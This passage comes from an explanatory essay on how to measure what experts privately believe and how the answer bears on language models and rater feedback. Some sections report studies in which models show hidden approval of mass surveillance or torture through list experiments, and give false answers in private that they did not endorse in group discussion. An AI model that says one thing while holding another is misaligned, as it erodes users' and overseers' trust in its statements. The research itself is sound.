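These were ordinary citizens, and researchers have published many studies of this misperception about climate change. There is no such literature on what sleep researchers believe about one another. The best results also came when the prompt supplied the true level of support, which is unknown for a group of experts. A model told that 40 percent of sleep researchers privately doubt the drug might estimate quite well how many doubters they think there are, but someone would first have to measure the true percentage.

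### Agreement with what experts say in public

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 models' answers to 885 propositions with the 45,983 answers that 179 prominent academic economists had given to the same propositions on a long-running panel. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45 percent (Grok 4.1) and 65 percent (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. They were within one step of it on a five-point scale 78 to 97 percent of the time.

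Matching the answers of the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* doesn't show that the models have learned what economists believe. The panel publishes its answers with names attached, so colleagues can look them up. *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015* (elidourado, 2015) records that Daron Acemoglu of MIT disagreed, with a confidence of 5, that the Federal Reserve should wait for inflation to rise before raising interest rates, and that he added a comment explaining why. If some panelists chose "uncertain" to stay out of a fight, a model that also chose "uncertain" would still score a match.

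A model's agreement with the panel's public answers can't show that it knows the economists' private beliefs. Disagreement can't show this either, because the model might be closer to those beliefs or might be wrong. Gürdal and Torul found that the models did worst on propositions that divided the economists, and they suggest that the training text gives no unified signal on these. One would also expect economists to be most careful about their signed answers on contested questions, but the data can't separate careful answers from honest disagreement.

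The models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the economists, but the models' short explanations were often worded more strongly than their answers. Gürdal and Torul scored each explanation by its similarity to five sample explanations, one for each point on the scale. By this measure, "strongly agree" got 22.3 percent of the weight. Gürdal and Torul think training on human feedback probably suppresses strong answers.

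The explanations matched the economists' most common answer only 29 to 38 percent of the time, much less often than the plain answers did, which is a reason not to read them as the real opinion of the models or the economists. Some of their extra conviction may come from the scoring method, which gives most of the weight to the nearest sample. Only anonymous answers from the same economists could show whether the explanations were closer to those economists' private views.

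The same limit applies to models that summarize a literature. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied high-temperature superconductivity, whose cause physicists have debated for decades. They selected nearly 18,000 highly cited papers and had a language model score how strongly each supported nine competing explanations. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. Specialists thought the overall pattern looked sensible, and the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions or used a different model on a sample of 50 papers.

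This is good evidence that a model can read a large literature consistently. Cheng and colleagues hope to go further and reconstruct the "collective belief structure" of a scientific community, but they didn't ask any physicists what they believe. A physicist who has privately stopped believing the theory she is known for would still count as a supporter, weighted by how much she published.

### Whether models face pressure of their own

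A model might also reach the experts' hidden conclusion from the trial figures in the sleep researcher's article. It could then be right about the drug but wrong about how many sleep researchers agree.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that pressure to conform makes it harder for language models to recover concealed beliefs. In societies with required beliefs, he says, most people cope by not thinking much about the subject, or by thinking one thing and saying another. Neither works well for people who must give detailed opinions on many related topics to authorities who also prize logic and coherence, so they have to deceive themselves more deeply. Hanson thinks language models are in this worst position. They face strong pressure to match elite consensus, yet they have absorbed more facts that undermine it than any human specialist, and users expect them to explain their views at length.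 He also thinks it is harder for models than for people to think one thing and say another. He compares the models to Winston in Orwell's *1984*, whom the state makes believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and he worries that this may be bad for the models themselves.

Readers who replied to Hanson challenged several steps of the argument. It assumes that elite consensus conflicts with strong evidence, and one reader asked for an example in which the conflict is as plain as 2 + 2 = 5. Another thought the pressure was modest and declining, since early models deferred to mainstream medicine more than recent ones do. The same reader thought companies had good reason to reduce it further, because training a model to reason badly about one topic can make it worse at others. Readers also complained that Hanson had misidentified the source of the pressure, which they attributed to companies protecting their brands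 and avoiding lawsuits.

A model could also repeat the consensus without any pressure, because the consensus dominates its training text. This can be a good thing. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, which was not written in response to Hanson, argues that chatbots may bring scientific expertise back to the center of public life and give people a more unified picture of the facts. It points out that even Grok, whose developers have tried to make it fit their ideology, is surprisingly accurate about vaccines, evolution and climate change.

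Both sides could be right about different questions. If nearly all climate scientists say what they believe and have good evidence for it, a model that favors their consensus gives better answers, but if many sleep researchers are only pretending to agree, a model that favors theirs repeats the pretense. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard described the drawback in a remark quoted by Willison (2024), complaining that models always restated accepted beliefs and left the "mistaken impression that there's nothing to explore." He was describing the models of mid-2024, so the complaint may fit current ones less well.

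Hanson's claim that models can hardly think one thing and say another is testable. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) applied a survey method called the list experiment to models. It asks respondents how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some lists contain an extra, sensitive statement, and if those lists get a higher average count, some respondents must agree with it. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all showed approval of mass surveillance, and there was some approval of torture and of a nuclear first strike. Adding a statement that should not have affected the average count did not change it.

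*Believed but Not Said* (2026) found a similar gap in group discussions where some participants pushed a false claim. The other models gave the false answer in private much more often than they endorsed it in the discussion. Both results count against Hanson on this point, because a model's statements in one setting didn't reliably indicate what it would produce in another. Neither study examined professional consensus, so they don't show that a model secretly doubts what a guideline says.

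### Simulated groups that hide their views

A developer without access to experts' private views might try to simulate them. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of language models reproduce pluralistic ignorance. Each group had 20 members discussing a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The instructions gave 16 members a private belief against the policy and 4 a belief in favor. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, the members assigned to oppose the policy went along with it in public 64 to 94 percent of the time.

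Much of this comes from the design. The opponents were told that others seemed to support the policy and that their own goal was to fit in. A program then scored their statements by keyword and counted neutral ones as conformity. Many of the assigned beliefs were mild. For instance, an opponent of a ban on gas-powered leaf blowers was assigned the view that the goal was understandable but the timeline was too fast. Someone with that view could easily say something neutral without hiding anything.

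YS checked for some of these problems. When it removed both the hint about the others and the goal of fitting in, conformity was still 52 to 92 percent. But the instructions apparently still labeled the belief "private," which a model could take as a reason not to mention it. In a check on one model, the keyword scores agreed with human judges 82 percent of the time. The judges saw more conformity than the program did, so the scoring may not have exaggerated the result.

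The groups were also oddly stable. When one member announced serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26 percent of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48 percent for GPT-4o. With Llama 3.3, a shift that large occurred in 47 percent of scenarios when a member mentioned having spoken privately with several people who agreed, but in only 36 percent when a member cited a poll showing 80 percent opposition. In Kuran's theory, learning that most people share one's view should make it safe to speak.

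YS includes no matching experiment with people, so nobody can say whether 64 percent or 94 percent is closer to how a real committee behaves. Because the results varied so much between models, someone who simulated a panel of sleep researchers to estimate how many hide their doubts could get a very different answer by switching models. This kind of simulation also can't reveal what real experts believe, because the experimenter writes the private beliefs into the instructions.

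### When experts ask a model what their field thinks

Experts also use chatbots, which could create a feedback loop. Suppose a doubter among the 100 specialists in the earlier example asks a chatbot what her field thinks. The answer reflects the published balance of 60 endorsements to 10 doubts, so she concludes that she is nearly alone, although 39 colleagues share her doubt. If 3 of the 10 doubters who had been publishing now stop for the same reason, the next model will be trained on a literature in which about one opinion in ten is a doubt, even though nobody's private belief has changed.

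The loop could also work in the opposite direction. A chatbot answer that described the weak evidence and mentioned some specialists' reservations might show a doubter that others share her doubts. The direction depends on the answer's content and on whether experts treat it as evidence of what their colleagues think. A specialist who sees her colleagues every month may trust her own impression of their views more than the chatbot's answer.

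The nearest measurement concerns forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. An expert who consulted all three models would therefore get little more than one opinion.

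Spiro then checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models' on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They had, but mostly because the crowd's later forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to the outcomes. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't rule one out.

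Any influence of chatbots on the forecasters would also have been hard to detect this early. The later forecasts came from just after February 1, 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long and the three models in the comparison didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. People may have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, and Spiro suspects that the models picked up these biases from human text, though five subject areas are too few to be sure.

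None of this measures what experts think their colleagues believe. A direct test could ask specialists to estimate how many of their colleagues doubt a treatment, show half of them a chatbot's answer, then ask everyone again. Comparing the estimates with an anonymous survey of the same specialty would show whether the chatbot had made them more or less accurate. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the loop remains a plausible guess.

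## Ways to elicit and use experts' actual beliefs

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the insomnia drug works long term could get three different accurate answers. One is that the long trials were small and lost many of their patients. Another is that the guidelines recommend the drug and six out of seven published opinions favor it. The third is that forty percent of specialists privately doubt it. A developer has to decide whether a model should report the published evidence, the experts' public position or their private belief. Only the private belief requires special methods to find out.

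### Which belief a model should report

The best argument for relying on public statements is that experts have to defend them. A researcher who writes that a drug stops working must say which trials persuaded her, and her colleagues can reply. Readers can also look up who funds her. An anonymous doubter may have only a hunch, a grudge against the manufacturer or a trial she misremembers, and nobody can ask her about it. A manufacturer could also manipulate an anonymous survey by urging friendly doctors to fill it in.

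However, experts know things the published record leaves out. A specialist may have watched dozens of patients relapse, or heard about a failed trial that nobody published. Private beliefs can also differ between two fields whose published records are identical, as in the example of the 1,000 experts.

Experts' private opinions add evidence only if they are based on more than the published record. If 40 experts all formed their private doubts by reading the same three published trials, a reader who counts both the trials and the doubts counts the trials twice.

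Whether to report the evidence, experts' public position, or their private beliefs depends partly on the question. A patient who asks whether a drug works mainly needs the evidence, while one who asks what her doctor is likely to prescribe needs the public position. A journalist who asks what specialists really think can be answered only with their private beliefs.

A model could also report the evidence, the official guidance and experts' private opinions separately. For a drug, it might report that the long trials are small, that the guidelines recommend the drug anyway, and that 20 of 50 specialists in a recent anonymous survey doubted its long-term effect. The user could then see that the guidelines and some specialists disagree, and could use the survey's date and size to judge how far to trust the figure. But most questions have no such survey. In those cases the model should tell the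 user that nobody has measured private opinion, because any estimate it made would come largely from the published record, which may be distorted.

### When a question is sensitive

To find out what experts believe, it helps to know why they would distort their answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people do so only if they have in mind someone who might judge them, think that person could learn or guess their answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one.

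The sleep researcher's grade meets all four conditions. She is thinking of her client, who keeps her name beside the grade, seems to expect the answer that matches her article, and might not hire her again. Removing any one of these conditions should let her give the grade she believes is right. Most survey methods try to stop others from learning a respondent's answer, since a survey can't change what a client or a grant committee wants.

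In this theory, respondents can also judge themselves. A professor who has taught for twenty years that the drug works may not want to admit her doubt even to herself, and hiding her answer from others would not help.

### Anonymous surveys

The simplest method is to ask experts directly without recording who they are, but a form without names can still identify people. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87 percent of Americans. In a specialty of thirty people, a form that asked for gender, one of five countries and one of three career stages would have as many possible combinations of answers as there are specialists.

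Written comments can reveal who wrote them, because a colleague may recognize a favorite argument and software can compare the writing style with signed papers. Multiple-choice answers avoid this but leave out the expert's reasons. Even a published total can reveal individual answers. If all thirty specialists in a survey say they doubt a drug, everyone knows what each one answered.

Experts also have to believe the promise of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that any researcher can make such a promise, and that stressing it can alert people to how sensitive the question is. It would be more convincing if a professional society sent each member a one-time code and a separate organization collected the answers without knowing who had which code. Neither organization could then identify a respondent without the other's help.

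### List experiments

A list experiment, which Chupilkin used on language models, hides each answer in a count. Half of the experts, chosen at random, see three harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country," and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three and a fourth, "I doubt that the drug works after the first month." Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average, so

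share who doubt = average count with the fourth statement − average count without it.

If the averages are 2.0 and 1.6, about 40 percent of the experts doubt the drug. An expert who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether she is one of them. Because answering "four" would reveal that she is, researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

The method assumes that the fourth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other three, and that people count honestly and correctly. It also needs many respondents, because the number of harmless statements that apply varies from person to person, which adds noise to the averages.

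A list experiment is noisier than a direct question, so it gives a more accurate estimate only if the direct question's bias is large enough. Blair and colleagues calculated this threshold, and *Errata*, a later note correcting their paper, puts it at 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 3.9 points for 2,000. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 18 points with 100 experts. In most specialties, a direct anonymous question would therefore be the better choice unless a great many respondents lied.

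List experiments can also confuse respondents. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each individual, and in both the lists did worse than direct questions. Among Ugandan businesses, about 18 percent of reports of tax evasion were false with the list, compared with 5 percent with a direct question. In a study of voting, some people seem to have picked a reasonable-looking number without really counting. Scientists might follow the instructions more carefully, but they might also be quicker to see what the list is for.

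### Randomized response

In randomized response, an expert answers one of two questions chosen at random, and only she knows which. For example, she might use a spinner that lands on "Is the claim true?" with probability 0.7 and "Is the claim false?" with probability 0.3, then tell the researcher only "yes" or "no."

A believer says yes with probability 0.7 and a disbeliever with probability 0.3. If *b* is the share of believers, the expected share of yes answers is

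0.7*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*) = 0.30 + 0.40*b*.

If 46 percent of the experts say yes, then *b* is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 40 percent.

Because the spinner adds noise, the survey needs about 6.5 times as many people to be as precise as a direct question with honest answers. A hundred experts would give an estimate about as precise as 15 honest experts asked directly.

The protection is also only partial. If 40 percent of the field believes the claim, a yes raises the chance that a particular expert believes it to 61 percent, and a no lowers it to 22 percent. Setting the spinner to 0.6 instead of 0.7 would protect experts more, but the survey would need 26 times as many people as one that asked directly to get the same precision.

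Even a small number of false answers can distort the estimate a lot. An expert who privately rejects the claim may have to say yes because the spinner landed on the question of whether it is false, and she may worry that her yes will look like belief. If a quarter of the people who should say yes say no instead, the share of yes answers falls from 46 to 34.5 percent, and the estimated share of believers falls from 40 to 11 percent. If a quarter of the believers lied when asked directly, the estimate would be 30 percent.

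Bursztyn and colleagues review evidence suggesting that people often don't trust the method. In one set of experiments, more than 79 percent of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to keep them anonymous. Studies that compared its estimates with individual records found that it did poorly in many settings. Some estimates were even negative, which can happen when too few people say yes as instructed.

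### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioral scientist at MIT, proposed a different approach in 2004. Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty instead of hiding answers. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer. An answer then earns

ln(share who gave it / share that respondents predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of respondents give an answer and the prediction was 15 percent, it earns ln 2, or 0.69. An answer that is less common than predicted loses points. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so people have a reason to take them seriously.

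Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted can encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who doubts a drug will usually expect more doubters than a believer does. She should therefore think the group underestimates how common doubt is, and that admitting hers will earn points.

Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and revise them rationally in light of their own opinions. It also assumes that they care about the score and expect everyone else to answer honestly.

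The last assumption is a serious weakness when people are afraid. Suppose 40 percent of specialists privately doubt the drug, and respondents predict that 15 percent will say so. If everyone is honest, admitting doubt earns ln(0.40/0.15), or 0.98. If only a quarter of the doubters are honest, 10 percent of respondents admit doubt, and each earns ln(0.10/0.15), or −0.41. Endorsing the drug then earns slightly more than zero, so doubters earn more by hiding their doubt.

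Truth serum also doesn't remove the fear of exposure. It leaves all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions in place and adds a reward, but a bonus of a few dollars is unlikely to outweigh the loss of a grant. Paying the bonus can even increase the risk of exposure, because somebody has to link each person's answers to a payment.

The predictions are useful even if nobody gets a bonus. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, a page about research applying the method to medical diagnoses and political forecasts, describes them as revealing what people know about other people's knowledge. They would also measure pluralistic ignorance. If 40 percent of specialists anonymously doubt the drug and the average specialist predicts 15 percent, the average specialist underestimates doubt in the field by 25 percentage points.

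### The survey of questionable research practices

The best-known use of truth serum on experts is a survey that Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The anonymous survey asked respondents whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that didn't work.

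The researchers promised to make a charitable donation for each respondent. They told the truth serum group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by a published scoring method. Donating the money let the researchers reward honesty without identifying respondents.

| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
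| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After correcting for the ten comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. Truth serum tended to have more effect on answers about practices that respondents found harder to defend, although this pattern was weaker without the question about falsifying data. The researchers couldn't tell whether the reward or the explicit request for honesty caused the effect.

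They also asked psychologists to guess how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. Combining these guesses with the admissions gave higher estimates. For falsifying data, the combined estimate was 9 percent, though only 1.7 percent of the truth serum group had admitted it.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, object that many of the questions were ambiguous. For example, a careful researcher who runs dozens of extra analyses can't report every measure, so they would have to answer yes to the first question in the table. Fiedler and Schwarz also point out that having done something once isn't the same as doing it regularly.

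Fiedler and Schwarz therefore reworded most of the questions and asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each practice and how often. Forty-seven percent said they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but when the researchers took frequency into account, this applied to only about 10 percent of published findings.

They also doubted that psychologists could estimate their colleagues' behavior. When they asked 35 Dutch graduate students what share of all hypothesis tests involved each practice, the guesses were close to the share of American psychologists who had admitted ever using that practice. Those are very different quantities, so the students were probably relying on a vague sense of how common each practice sounded. If the American psychologists did the same, their 9 percent estimate for falsifying data is weak evidence of how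 common it is.

The yes-or-no format may also have led to undercounting, because some people apparently answer "no" when they have done something only rarely. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, John and her colleagues found that respondents admitted to an average of 3.8 out of 25 practices when they could only say yes or no, but to 6.0 when they could answer "once or twice."

These criticisms mostly concern the estimates of how common the practices are. They weaken the comparison between the two groups less, because both groups read the same ambiguous questions. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that an anonymous survey can miss some of what scientists would admit with more encouragement. But it measured what scientists had done, not whether they privately doubted something their field endorses.

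### Later tests of truth serum

More recent results are less encouraging. Two of the tests were registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before the researchers collect data, so the researchers can't change their hypothesis to fit the results. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, failed to replicate an earlier positive result. It found no significant difference between answers with and without the method, though the study could have missed a small effect.

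In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten statements that sounded socially undesirable, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." The average agreement score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was about 23 with truth serum and 25 without it, although they had expected truth serum to increase agreement. Paying half of the bonus midway through, to show that the reward was real, made no difference.

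Truth serum may have backfired by making people feel that their answers were under scrutiny. Neville and Williams also suggest that they may have misjudged which answers were undesirable. For example, their fairly young participants may have thought it acceptable to agree that younger people are usually more productive at work.

The same uncertainty would affect a survey of experts. If more specialists reported doubts about a drug under truth serum, this would suggest greater honesty only if doubt was the risky answer. Among doctors who fear looking too close to drug companies, endorsing the drug may be riskier.

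### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The results usually differed by less than 10 percentage points. Where researchers expected people to hide something, direct questions understated it by 3.5 points on average, according to the corrected figures. Direct questions understated vote selling by 8.4 points, and they overstated support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points in studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate it. They found about 4 points more racial prejudice than the lists did, even though one would expect people to hide it, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

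Comparisons with individual records sometimes show much larger errors. Bursztyn and colleagues report that in some studies, estimates from direct questions were less than half the true rates of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating. But Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched official records 96 percent of the time.

The two kinds of evidence differ partly because they cover different subjects, and people who admit to tax evasion could face a fine. Comparing a list experiment with a direct question will also understate the bias if people don't trust the list and hide the same belief there.

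A gap of a few points can still mean that most people with an unpopular view are hiding it. When people hide a belief, the gap is the share who hold it multiplied by the share of them who deny it. If 40 percent of specialists doubt a drug, a gap of 3.5 points means that about 9 percent of the doubters hide their doubts. If only 5 percent doubt it, the same gap means that 70 percent of the doubters hide their doubts.

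These figures describe how people answer surveys, where they usually have some privacy. They don't measure the gap between what an expert believes and what she writes in signed articles, which could be much larger. Still, judging by these figures, a direct anonymous question would probably come within a few points of the truth on most subjects, and the more elaborate methods would add more noise than they removed bias.

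### Changes to expert feedback for AI

Developers could apply some of this with existing methods. An easy first step would be to record, for each judgment, who could have linked it to the expert when she made it. Anonymous ID numbers in a published dataset don't show this, because the client may have known the experts' names.

A developer could also have some experts judge an item under their names and others judge the same item anonymously. A difference between the two groups' judgments could show that some experts are protecting their reputations, though not which ones. Consistency checks and strategyproof rules cannot reveal such experts.

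Anonymity makes quality control harder, because a company can't drop a careless rater it can't identify. The company could mix questions with known answers into each anonymous batch and discard batches in which too many of those questions were answered wrong. This would catch carelessness without revealing who was responsible, as long as the known answers weren't disputed.

Datasets should also keep the whole distribution of answers. If 12 of 20 specialists prefer the cautious answer about the insomnia drug, recording only the majority answer hides that eight disagreed. A model trained on the split could learn that the question is contested. However, the distribution will still be wrong if some of the eight misreported their views to protect themselves.

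A developer may have good reasons to want a health chatbot to follow official guidelines even if some specialists disagree with them. Raters could then answer two questions about each pair of responses: which one follows the guidelines better, and which one they think is better. The sleep researcher could choose the confident response for the first question without misrepresenting her beliefs. Her answer to the second would still be sensitive if her name was on it, so it would be best to collect it anonymously.

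Another possible tool is peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers compare with other people's. Truth serum is one such method. A related method from 2005 rewards a rater whose answer helps predict another rater's, but the organizer has to know in advance how the raters expect one another to answer. Truth serum doesn't require that, and computer scientists have since adapted it to yes-or-no questions in groups as small as three.

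Such payments could improve on a bonus for agreement, which encourages raters to choose the answer they expect others to choose. Suppose raters expect an even split between two answers, but 70 percent actually prefer the cautious one. With truth serum, the cautious answer earns ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, and the confident one loses 0.51. But these methods reward anything raters have in common, which can include a shared idea of what the client wants to hear. If most raters choose the answer they think will please the client, an honest rater can lose money.

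### A signed-versus-anonymous experiment

An experiment could measure how much experts' feedback changes when they can be identified, and whether that change affects a model trained on the feedback. It would need a large specialty, such as psychiatry, because a group of thirty experts would be too small to give clear results or keep its members anonymous.

Suppose 400 psychiatrists each compare 40 pairs of model answers. Twenty pairs concern disputed claims, such as the long-term effect of a common drug, where one answer is clearly safer for a psychiatrist's reputation. The other twenty concern technical questions where either answer is safe. Half of the psychiatrists, chosen at random, learn at the start that the client and readers of the published dataset will see their names. The rest use one-time codes, and the client sees only totals. Both groups get the same pay and guidelines.

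Each psychiatrist should grade under only one condition, because someone who has already signed a grade may repeat it anonymously just to be consistent. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys* supports making a change like this once, at the start of a survey, so that researchers can check whether it worked and measure its effect on many answers. Here, researchers could check by asking the psychiatrists at the end whether they thought anyone could trace their answers.

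With 200 psychiatrists in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 14 percentage points on a single pair. It could detect an average gap of about 5 points across the 20 disputed pairs if each psychiatrist's answers were only weakly correlated (0.1). Detecting a gap of 3.5 points, the average that Blair and colleagues found for things people hide, would take about 900 psychiatrists in total.

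If reputation matters, the signed group should choose the safer answer more often than the anonymous group on the disputed pairs, and the two groups should answer the technical pairs similarly. If the anonymous raters were instead just more careless, their answers would move toward an even split on both kinds of pairs, and they would do worse on any technical questions with known answers.

Forty pairs are too few to train a reward model, so a second stage would cover more. If each psychiatrist judged another 40 pairs, each group would produce 8,000 judgments, enough for four on each of 2,000 pairs. The researchers could then train one reward model on the signed judgments and another on the anonymous ones, repeat the training several times to measure chance variation, and compare the models' scores for new answers. If the model trained on signed judgments consistently scored the safer answers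 higher than the other model did, the effect of being identifiable would have carried over to the reward model.

Such a difference wouldn't show which group was right. Psychiatrists might think harder before signing, or they might only be more cautious, and some in the anonymous group might still hide their beliefs. The researchers could learn more by choosing disputed claims that large trials were about to test. They could then check which group's judgments had been closer to the results. With 20 claims, though, they could detect only a large difference in accuracy.
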